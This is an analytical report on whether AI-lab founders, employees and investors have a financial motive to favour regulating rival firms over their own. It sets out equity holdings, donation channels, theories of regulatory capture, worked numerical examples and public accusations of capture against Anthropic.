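# Whether AI-lab shareholders favour regulating rivals over regulating their own firms

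## Who holds AI-lab equity and how it becomes policy money

Founders, employees and early backers of frontier AI companies are becoming large funders of AI policy work and political campaigns in the United States. These companies build the most capable general-purpose models, and the two most relevant here are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. These funders' shares, options and other ownership stakes (lab equity, for short) are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and several of the largest holders have promised to give most of theirs away. A lab-equity donor is a person or foundation that gives money from such a stake, or that still holds one while giving.

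One hypothesis is that these donors will favour rival-binding rules over self-binding ones. A rival-binding rule mainly burdens competitors of the firm whose shares the donor owns. The standard examples are export controls that keep advanced chips out of China, limits on open-weight models (which anyone can download, run and modify) and measures aimed at Chinese developers. A self-binding rule, such as liability for harms or a pause in development, materially burdens the donor's own firm, whether or not it also burdens others.

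Well before Anthropic's shares were on public sale, the Transformer article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quoted a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who expected donors from inside the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give wherever they calculate the money will do most good, has a following among Anthropic's staff.

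### The holders

Anthropic's ownership is much better documented than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, the S-1, before going public in November 2026. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company: Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Early in 2026 Forbes put each founder's stake at about 1.8%, but the S-1 allows a better estimate of about 1.4% each, or 10% for the seven together. Each founder holds roughly 240 million shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*, out of an implied total of about 16.9 billion on a "fully diluted" count, which treats options and convertible notes as if they were already shares. Each planned to sell only a little over 3.3 million shares in the offering, as the Russian site Astera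 reported in *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, so they still hold nearly all their shares.

All seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, together worth $112 billion at the offering price. In its S-1, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have settled neither the timing nor the recipients (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). A founder who keeps the pledge in full would still own about 48 million shares, worth some $4.2 billion at the closing price of 23 November. The pledge therefore greatly reduces a founder's personal interest in the share price but does not eliminate it.

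Anthropic has about 5,300 employees below its founders, according to Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. About half of them pledge shares to charity through a company matching programme. Anthropic adds three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every one pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would draw about $53 billion in matches at $95 a share. Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares to meet pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Employees choose the charities, so they also decide where the company's matching shares go.

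The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic owns the fund outright and will decide what it pays for. The company has ruled out using those shares for lobbying or political donations, as dpa-AFX reported in *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

OpenAI's ownership is known only in broad outline. When its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it, held a stake worth $130 billion and Microsoft held 27%, worth $135 billion, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Employees and other investors held the remaining stake of a little under half, and how much of that belongs to named executives is far less clear than at Anthropic. OpenAI's founders have also promised large portions of their stock to charity, according to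 UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*. The Foundation is itself a lab-equity donor, with an initial $25 billion commitment that covers health research and "AI resilience". Its board was almost identical to the company's at the time of the restructuring, so its grants are hard to treat as independent of OpenAI.

Anthropic's early outside investors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who both backed its first funding round. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give largely through Coefficient Giving (until late 2025, Open Philanthropy), one of the biggest funders of AI safety work and the main funder of Transformer. In 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist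 wife* (Coacci, 2025) put the stake at $500 million. A rise in Anthropic's shares no longer makes the couple richer, but it gives the non-profit more to give away. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and has said that having too little he can readily sell is a big constraint on his giving. It is unclear what he still holds in Anthropic. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another early backer, invested $500 million, and after its collapse the stake was sold for $884 million to repay customers, Fortune (2025) reported.

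The biggest outside holders, however, are companies. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Google competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models. Nvidia, which took part in a $26 billion private placement alongside the offering, makes the chips that export controls keep out of China. A rule that hurts Anthropic's rivals can therefore hurt one of its own shareholders, so its investors do not all have the same interests in regulation.

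### How shares turn into cash

Owners of shares in a private company mostly cannot spend that wealth. One way to sell the shares is a tender offer, in which buyers, with the company's agreement, offer a set price for shares that staff already hold. In mid-February 2026 Anthropic closed a funding round at a valuation of $380 billion. Less than two weeks later it opened a tender offer that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. It was their first chance to sell, and Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find willing sellers.

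A public offering goes further by letting anyone buy the shares on an exchange. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, or about $1.1 trillion counting only shares already issued. Trading began the next day at $111.50, and by 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64.

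Most holders still have to wait to sell because of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after an offering. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most existing holders and up to 365 for the founders and anyone with more than 0.5%. The Tech Portal lists some exceptions, including one that allowed employees other than the founders to sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Counted from 18 November, the two periods end in mid-May and mid-November 2027 at the latest, and each can end sooner once Anthropic has reported certain quarterly results.

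The midterm elections took place on 3 November 2026, before any shares had traded on the exchange, so Anthropic staff must have funded their political gifts in that campaign from salaries, the tender offer, borrowing or older savings. The 2028 campaign is the first national one that the founders' locked-up shares can fund.

Many donors will give their shares directly instead of selling them first. US tax law lets someone who donates shares that have risen in value deduct their full market price and also avoid tax on the gain, a double benefit that UCLA Law describes. Donors usually give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor puts in shares, takes the deduction at once, and recommends grants later. No rule requires the account to pay out anything in a given year, so the money can stay there for a long time.

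Anthropic's match makes giving to charity even more attractive relative to political giving. Suppose an employee has 1,000 shares at $87.64. If she pledges them to charity with a three-for-one match, about $350,000 becomes available for grants. If she sells them to support a politician, she has $87,640 minus tax on the gain, and she gets no deduction or match. Most employee equity that reaches AI policy will therefore probably go through charities, though much of the equity given to charity will fund other causes, such as malaria nets or animal welfare.

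### The routes into policy

US law treats each way of spending money on policy differently, and the differences determine what an outsider can find out about a donor.

| Route | Who decides | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to a charity, a 501(c)(3) | The donor, or a grantmaker acting for the donor | Private foundations list their grants. Sponsors of donor-advised funds list grants but not who recommended them. Other charities need not name donors. |
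| Gift to a 501(c)(4), a non-profit that may lobby and do some election work | The donor makes the gift; the group's leaders choose how to spend it | The group's totals, but in general not its donors |
| Gift to a federal candidate | The individual | Name, employer and amount, once gifts pass $200 |
| Gift to a super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates | The individual or company gives; the committee picks the races | Donors and amounts. If the donor is a 501(c)(4), often only that group's name. |
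| Corporate lobbying | The company's management | Quarterly spending, the issues and the bodies lobbied, but not the position the firm took |

Charities may not support candidates and may lobby only within limits, but they can pay for the research, model legislation and expert testimony that lobbyists use. Groups can also refuse donations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, whereas Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. A group with no lab-equity donors may therefore have turned them away.

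The public record is thinnest for 501(c)(4) groups. The best-known recipient in this field is Public First Action, a bipartisan group that supports AI safeguards and backs candidates. Anthropic's gifts to it in 2026, totalling $40 million, are public because Anthropic chose to announce them. In its first announcement, the company stressed the transparency of AI models. In the second, it also asked for tighter chip export controls and action against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. An employee could give to the same group anonymously and without having to explain why.

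Gifts to candidates are the most visible form of policy money and the smallest. For the 2026 elections, the law capped them at $3,500 per candidate per election. It also bars foreign citizens without permanent residence from giving, which rules out part of any AI company's workforce. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes the donor's employer but cannot show whether the money came from shares or salary.

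Companies may not give to federal candidates from their own funds, but they can set up a political action committee that collects donations from staff. Anthropic has registered one called AnthroPAC. Employees may give it up to $5,000 each, according to a Bloomberg report that Daily AI News cites in *AI Giant Anthropic Files to Launch 'AnthroPAC' Amid Clash With Trump Administration*. The committee chooses which candidates get the money, so its choices would be poor evidence of what any one contributor wanted.

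### Company, executive, employee, investor

The same confusion can arise on a larger scale when observers treat a company's lobbying, an executive's speech, an engineer's campaign gift and an investor's grant as evidence of what "Anthropic" or "the labs" want, even though different people made each decision.

Corporate lobbying is the easiest kind of policy money to misread as shareholder opinion. Anthropic's seven founders own about a tenth of the company but control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, through a single special share held by their own company, the Founder LLC. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stake and still help to cast that vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints a majority of the directors, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its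 S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On either reading, Anthropic's position on a bill reflects the judgement of a few people at the top, and nobody polled the staff or the holders of the other nine-tenths of the shares.

A company's position also doesn't have to match its shareholders' financial interest. Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). OpenAI's directors must not consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions, under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced with the company's restructuring. Either company could in principle support a rule restricting itself even if most of its investors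 would vote against it.

Inferring the company's views from its staff's is just as unreliable. FEC records compiled by Transformer show that Anthropic employees gave $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom supporters describe as AI safety champions. Fifteen people could have supplied that sum by giving all four the legal maximum for a primary and a general election. The donations show that some employees care a great deal about electing such candidates, but they reveal almost nothing about the thousands who gave no money.

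Executives' own preferences are hard to infer because they act both for the company and for themselves. When Dario Amodei endorses a bill as chief executive, he commits the company and has to consider customers, regulators and investors. A gift from his own shares would be better evidence of his own preferences, but most of those shares are locked up for another year. Outside investors answer to no one at the firm and can fund groups that oppose its work. Tallinn, for example, invested in Anthropic and also funds groups that want a pause in the work it does.

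## How the cost of a rule divides between a firm and its rivals

A rule that costs a company money can still make its shareholders richer if it costs competitors more and enough of their customers switch to the company. Economists worked out most of this between the 1960s and the 1980s, with railways, oil refiners and mines in mind. The reasoning applies fairly well to AI companies, though not in every case.

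### Why firms ask for regulation

The University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that it mostly serves them. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over who enters the market, action against substitutes, and official price-fixing. The drawback of cash is that it attracts new firms, which then share it. He argued that American oil refiners had import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, because they would have had to split a subsidy with every new refinery.

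For AI companies, entry and substitutes matter most. Stigler's example of a substitute was margarine, which butter producers wanted to suppress. An open-weight model is roughly the same kind of substitute for a closed lab's paid service.

In the early 1930s, American railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and every state limited trucks' size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, since trucks threatened long hauls less. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits his theory, but the link with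 road quality fits a public-interest explanation just as well, since heavy trucks break up bad roads.

Most people now know the idea as regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry rather than the public. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five weaknesses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder version, in which a rule may do real good for health or safety and still reduce competition. The milder version is the one that matters for AI, because people can value a safety rule and still notice that it helps some firms.

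*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules find enough supporters to pass. Its author, Bruce Yandle, was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission and had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for another federal body. He expected industry to oppose the expensive ones, but some of the industry representatives he met did not, and a few worried that he might get rid of the rules. His explanation starts from laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they then have the Sunday market to themselves. The moral case gives politicians a public reason to act, and the firms that profit bring resources.

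In Yandle's theory, the bootleggers who support a rule because they profit from it and the Baptists who support it on moral grounds are different people. A donor who owns shares in an AI company and thinks advanced AI is dangerous can be both, so either motive could explain their support for a chip-control bill. The theory explains why a coalition holds together, but it was never meant to measure how much each side contributed. Yandle called it "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

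### From a rival's cost to a firm's value

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman worked out when a firm profits from raising its competitors' production costs. They compared this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive rivals out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require that loss. A rival with higher costs cuts its output at once, so the firm can raise its price or gain market share even if no rival goes bankrupt. They mention that a compulsory product standard, for example, may shut out rivals while costing the firm behind it almost nothing.

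Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. If the dominant firm keeps its output steady, it gains when the market price rises by more than its own average cost. How far the price rises depends on how much the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) has gone up, and on how buyers and fringe firms respond. The condition is:

> ΔAC ÷ ΔMC < 1 ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in the fringe's marginal cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises, ε measures how strongly buyers cut back and εₛ how strongly fringe firms expand. With invented values of σ = 0.5, ε = 1 and εₛ = 2, the right-hand side is one half, so the dominant firm profits from any measure that raises its own average cost by less than half as much as it raises the fringe's marginal cost. If buyers respond less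 to price, the firm can bear more of the cost itself and still profit.

Several large labs compete at the top of the AI market, so the picture of one giant and a fringe fits it badly. A simpler formula keeps the main idea and works for any number of firms. It uses the diversion ratio, a term from merger analysis that Salop and Scheffman do not use, for the share of business lost by one firm that moves to a given competitor:

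> change in the firm's value = −(its own cost) + (diversion ratio × rivals' loss)

A shareholder's gain is that sum times the stake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs an AI company $2 billion and its rivals $30 billion, and that the company gains a fifth of what its rivals lose. It gains $6 billion from them, which leaves it $4 billion ahead after its own costs. Someone who owns 1.8% of the company gains $72 million. A stake of about 1.4%, which is what each Anthropic founder holds, gains $56 million, and an employee with 0.001% gains $40,000.

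The company gains whenever the diversion ratio exceeds 2/30, or about 0.07. At a ratio of 0.05, it would lose half a billion dollars from the same rule. Whether it gains therefore depends on what the rivals' customers do next, which is hard to predict. If an open-weight model disappears, someone who ran it because it cost almost nothing may use another cheap model, or none, instead of buying an expensive subscription. A lab that is short of computing power may also be unable to serve the customers who do come.

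If a liability rule costs every developer $2 billion and they all raise prices by a similar amount, customers have no reason to switch, so the second term is zero. The company then loses $2 billion, the 1.8% holder loses $36 million and the employee loses $20,000. The 1.8% holder's position differs by $108 million between the two rules. This difference is the only economic reason to expect lab shareholders to prefer rules that bind rivals.

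However, Salop and Scheffman found that a cost falling equally on every firm can still raise the industry's profits, so a rule that binds every firm does not necessarily hurt them. This requires barriers that keep newcomers out, buyers who hardly respond to price, and a rule that raises marginal cost by more than average cost. Prices then rise by more than average cost does. These conditions are demanding, and the one about buyers is doubtful for much of the AI market because cheap open-weight models are available.

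The formula also leaves out any harm a rule prevents. Suppose a disaster would wipe out a $1.5 trillion company, and the liability rule cut the chance of that disaster by 0.2 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $3 billion to the company's shareholders, more than the rule costs them. How seriously a shareholder takes such a disaster can therefore change which rules look profitable.

Shareholders also own other assets. A fund with the same percentage of every company in the first example shares a net loss of $26 billion, because the rivals' $30 billion loss exceeds the winner's $4 billion gain. Google, which owns part of Anthropic and also competes with it, is an extreme case. If it held 7% of the winning company and bore a tenth of the rivals' losses, it would gain $280 million on the shares and lose $3 billion on its own business. Founders and employees have the strongest incentive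 to favour rules that bind rivals, because most of their wealth is in one firm.

### Why a small holder should not bother

A gain of $40,000 may be a reason to support a rule, but it is a poor reason to spend money on one. Mancur Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary entry restating his 1965 argument, explains that people who share an interest often fail to act on it because each gets the benefit whether or not they helped to pay for it. If the people who stand to gain are identical, each collects a tenth of the return on their own effort in a group of ten, and a millionth in a group of a million.

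Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $10 million campaign would raise the chance of the $4 billion rule passing by five percentage points. The company's expected gain is $200 million, so the campaign is well worth funding. The 1.8% shareholder who funded it alone would spend $10 million for an expected gain of $3.6 million, and would break even only if the campaign raised the rule's chances by about 14 points. The employee's expected gain is $2,000. The maximum $3,500 gift to one candidate would have to raise the rule's chances by almost nine points to pay for itself, and no single gift of that size does.

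Olson saw two ways around the problem. The first is a small group. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, so the same campaign would bring them an expected $20 million, and they would profit if they split the cost. Each would still prefer the other six to pay. Olson noted that in such groups the member with the most at stake tends to carry most of the burden, which he called the "exploitation of the great by the small". The second is a private reward for those who take part, such as access, status or a better job.

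The founders control the company's votes, so they can have it pay for a political campaign instead of paying themselves. A $10 million campaign would then cost them about $1 million through their shares. Purely selfish shareholders would therefore leave most political spending to the company. An engineer who gives her own money to a group that backs chip controls is probably not doing it to raise the share price.

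The size of the stake makes this clearer. A 0.001% stake in Anthropic is about 169,000 shares, worth nearly $15 million at the close on 23 November. Those shares had lost some $4 million since the first trade four days earlier, a hundred times what the hypothetical rule would add to their value. However, Olson's argument is about actions that take significant effort or money. Signing a letter takes neither, nor does choosing which think tank receives shares that an employee has already pledged to charity. Self-interest could influence such choices even if nobody calculated the gain.

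Companies face the same problem. A measure that weakens Chinese developers helps every American lab, so each has some reason to let the others do the lobbying. Olson's reasoning suggests that the large labs may still act together because there are only a handful of them, and that the lab with the most to gain will do more than its share.

### Seven measures

The table applies the formula to a US lab that sells access to its models and does not publish their weights. Its entries are judgements about where costs probably fall, because the text of a bill does not provide a diversion ratio, and the details of a real bill could change any row.

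| Measure | Cost to the lab | Cost to its rivals | Where lost business goes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Very low | High for Chinese developers | Partly to US labs, mostly outside China | Rival-binding |
| Limits on open-weight models | None, or low | High for developers that publish weights | Partly to paid services, partly nowhere | Rival-binding |
| Measures against Chinese developers | Very low | High for those developers | To US labs and to other cheap models | Rival-binding |
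| Transparency duties | Low | Low, but higher for firms that publish little now | Hardly any moves | Close to neutral |
| Mandatory testing above a compute threshold | Moderate, mainly through delay | Similar for other large labs, none below the threshold | Possibly away from the lab | Self-binding |
| Liability for harms | Potentially high | Varies with size and assets | None if all pay alike, otherwise either way | Self-binding |
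| A pause in development | Very high | Very high for every firm covered | To any firm not covered | Self-binding |

Chip controls may also help the lab directly, since chips that cannot go to China are available to American buyers. But they burden Nvidia, which is an Anthropic shareholder. The diversion ratio may also be lower than it looks, because American labs sell little in China and so win hardly any of the business that Chinese developers lose there. The gain has to come from customers elsewhere.

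A ban on Chinese models in American offices works faster because it forces customers to choose another supplier. Rules against distillation belong in the same category because they protect a lab from competitors who train cheaply on its outputs. The lab may gain from these rules even if no customer switches suppliers.

Transparency duties come closest on the list to Salop and Scheffman's almost costless product standard. A lab that already publishes its safety policies and test results pays only for a little extra paperwork, while a rival that publishes nothing has to build the whole process and may have to reveal information it would rather keep private.

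Testing duties and liability can both shift business from the lab to its rivals. If testing duties apply only above a compute threshold (a cut-off set by the amount of computing used in training), a developer just below it can release a model while the lab waits for approval. Liability grows with the number of users and with the money available to pay claims. A small developer can go bankrupt before it has paid, and a victim may struggle to trace harm to the publisher of an open-weight model. A rich lab with many customers might therefore pay more than its rivals even when the rule's terms are the same for all of them. In the formula, the business the lab loses to rivals is part of its own cost.

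A pause costs the lab most because its share price depends largely on models it has not built yet. If the lab pauses alone, its customers can switch to any competitor that has not paused.

### Where the two-way split fails

A rule can be both "rival-binding" and "self-binding". The rule in the first worked example meets both of this report's definitions, because it cost the company $2 billion, a material sum, while most of the cost fell on competitors. A shareholder's interest in such a rule depends on whether its total effect is a gain or a loss.

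Fixed costs cause the most trouble in practice because they take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If every AI developer had to spend $50 million a year on audits and lawyers, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab with revenue of $50 billion and 25% for a start-up with revenue of $200 million. If the duty lowered the lab's value by $0.5 billion and eight start-ups worth $1 billion each gave up, the lab would gain $1.6 billion from their exit at a diversion ratio of 0.2 and end up $1.1 billion ahead. The numbers are again invented, but in this example the largest firm profits from a law that treats every firm equally.

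Regulation has also burdened small firms more than large ones in other industries. In Conversable Economist's account of Peltzman's views, large, established drug companies can bear the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, made the same argument about AI. They warned that developers might lobby for safety standards or rules on computing power that keep newcomers out, and noted that large firms bear compliance costs more easily because much of the cost is fixed. They cited Google's chief executive, who had praised the EU's data protection law as a model for regulating AI. Some analysts thought he liked the law because big companies had coped with it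 better than small ones. That is a guess about motive, and Vipra and Korinek were unsure whether the leading labs were trying to maximise profit at all.

The standard theory of raising rivals' costs fits fixed costs less well than variable ones. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that most of the early work dealt with variable costs. An annual audit bill is a fixed cost, so it does not change what it costs to serve one more customer. A start-up that can pay the bill therefore has no immediate reason to charge more, and the lab gains mainly from start-ups that close or never open.

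Stigler thought small firms had more influence under regulation than in an open market, because politicians consider the number of firms as well as their sales. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. Exemptions for AI developers below a certain size or compute threshold similarly help small firms, by removing most of the advantage that a fixed cost gives a large lab over start-ups. A start-up still bears the full cost once it grows past the threshold.

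Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Stigler and Olson to argue that laws written specifically for AI will end up protecting the biggest technology companies. He would rather rely on general law that predates AI, including ordinary claims for damages. His article is a legal argument and does not measure who gained from any AI statute. Like the table, though, it suggests that a large firm has more chances to shape a rule written for its industry than to shape general liability law.

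A general pause restricts a firm and its rivals alike. It looks like the most self-binding measure because it stops the firm from building its next product, but it stops everyone else from doing so too. The company with the best model when the pause begins keeps selling it, saves the cost of training a successor and faces no better model until the pause ends. This could make up for the lost growth if the leader had expected to be overtaken, but a leader that was pulling away would lose a great deal. In either case, the leader needs the pause to cover the competitors close behind it, including those abroad and those that rely on distillation, because any that are exempt would have time to catch up.

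### What a pledge changes

Anthropic's founders have promised 80% of their shares to charity, so the share price matters much less to their private wealth, but it still affects how much they can give. Of the $72 million that the 1.8% holder gains in the example, a founder who keeps the pledge retains $14.4 million and gives $57.6 million to causes he has chosen. If he trusts his own judgment about giving, he wants the donation to be as large as possible.

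How strongly he wants the rule depends on w, the value he places on a donated dollar relative to a dollar he keeps. His incentive is $72 million multiplied by (0.2 + 0.8w). If he cares nothing for the charities (w = 0), his incentive is $14.4 million, a fifth of what it was before the pledge. If he values donated and kept dollars equally (w = 1), the pledge doesn't change his incentive. If he thinks a donated dollar does twice as much good as one he keeps (w = 2), the rule is worth as much to him as $129.6 million of private money. People who volunteer to give away most of a fortune presumably put w at one or higher, so the pledge leaves their incentive unchanged or increases it.

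The company's matching programme can have the same effect on employees. Suppose the employee with 0.001% pledges half of it with a three-for-one match. She keeps 0.0005%, and the charities she picks would receive 0.002%. The $4 billion rule then brings her $20,000 and the charities $80,000, so the pledge raises the total that depends on the share price from $40,000 to $100,000.

A public-minded donor values his pledged shares for the grants they will fund, so he has a reason to accept a lower share price if he thinks a rule would do more good than the grants he would lose. Suppose a founder believes that the $2 billion liability rule would do as much good as $500 million in grants. The rule would cut the value of his pledged shares by $28.8 million, so if he is consistent, he supports it. The risk is that he will find it easy to believe that his grants matter more.

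Once a charity has sold its shares in a company and put the money elsewhere, a rule that helps the company no longer increases the charity's budget. A pledge cannot remove this financial interest, and a foundation that keeps its shares stays exposed to their price.

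## The case that self-interest shapes what lab shareholders support

People who think financial interest shapes the politics of lab shareholders disagree about which policies it leads them to support. Some expect shareholders to seek rules that hurt competitors. Others expect them to welcome rules for the whole industry, as long as small firms struggle to afford compliance. Still others expect them to mostly oppose regulation of any kind. For instance, a shareholder who wants to keep start-ups out of the market has reason to oppose exempting them from a safety law, while one who mainly fears Chinese developers has little reason to care about the exemption.

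Most of the public accusations concern Anthropic and its executives, so they bear much more on the founders, who control the company, than on employees or outside investors.

### Rules aimed at competitors

The simplest accusation is that Anthropic warns about dangerous AI to get rid of cheaper alternatives. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes this accusation about open-weight models. Amodei had told senators that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path", and he later called for federal power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The article approvingly quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summed up Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition".

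David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in July 2026, in response to claims that Chinese developers had built their open-weight models with stolen intellectual property. He argued that treating the models as tainted would scare off the American developers who build on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that he named two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Nvidia has made a similar accusation about chip export controls.

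The accusation is plausible because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and would lose little from limits on publishing them. But Amodei has not asked for a ban. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wrote in August 2026 that good rules could still leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular dangers. How much room depends on details he didn't give there.

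### Rules that incumbents can best afford

Sacks's best-known charge is that Anthropic is driving state regulation that harms start-ups. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and OpenAI said only after it had passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. On 13 October Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who then ran its policy work, shared an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks replied on X the next day. He accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that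 is damaging the startup ecosystem", as reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" and that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. In a reply on X, reported by Gizmodo, he said that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard. He argued that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could help everyone, and compared transparency about AI to the labels on food and medicine.

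A week later, Amodei (2025) gave a more specific answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups work with Anthropic, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

Sacks repeated the charge several times in 2026, but he changed it. On the 27 March edition of the All-In podcast, he said Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", but allowed that its reasons might be ideological and not commercial. He still called the regime a form of regulatory capture because it would create "moats" around the big companies, as MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group, reported. That claim is about who benefits from the rules, and it could be correct even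 if nobody at Anthropic ever thought about the share price, so it gives little support to the idea that shareholders choose rules out of self-interest.

In August Sacks warned that a federal AI agency would become "a DMV for AI", like the state offices that license American drivers, with models waiting in long queues for approval. In September Amodei proposed that the leading labs slow down together under outside evaluation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead without Washington. He wrote that they should stop pretending they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", or that METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested, was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduced the post.

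The commentator Erick Erickson extended the charge to shareholders in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic and both pay for AI safety advocacy, so "the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated". The column applies the fixed-cost argument to audits and contrasts them with liability, which grows with what a product does. A selfish Anthropic shareholder would therefore push for audits and keep quiet about liability, and the column points out that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. It also cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years.

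Erickson disclosed that Claude had written almost all of the column after he asked it to bring the material together. Claude's authorship is poor evidence for the column's argument, since a language model can write a persuasive case for many positions. The column's facts still need checking. For instance, it leaves out that Moskovitz and his wife had moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025.

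SB 53's exemption is a serious problem for the start-up argument. A company with revenue of $100 million pays nothing under the law, so compliance costs cannot drive it out of the market. The airline board could refuse to let a new carrier fly, whereas SB 53 requires disclosure. A federal approval process would be much more like the airline case, and the column warns that one based on model size would favour Anthropic over start-ups. But a size threshold usually spares developers of smaller models. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Amodei made the same point in August, when he said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage.

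The column also names Meta as the most exposed competitor because of its open models. By the column's figures, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it can pay for any audit. Limits on releasing model weights could hurt Meta by restricting what it sells or gives away, even though it can afford to comply.

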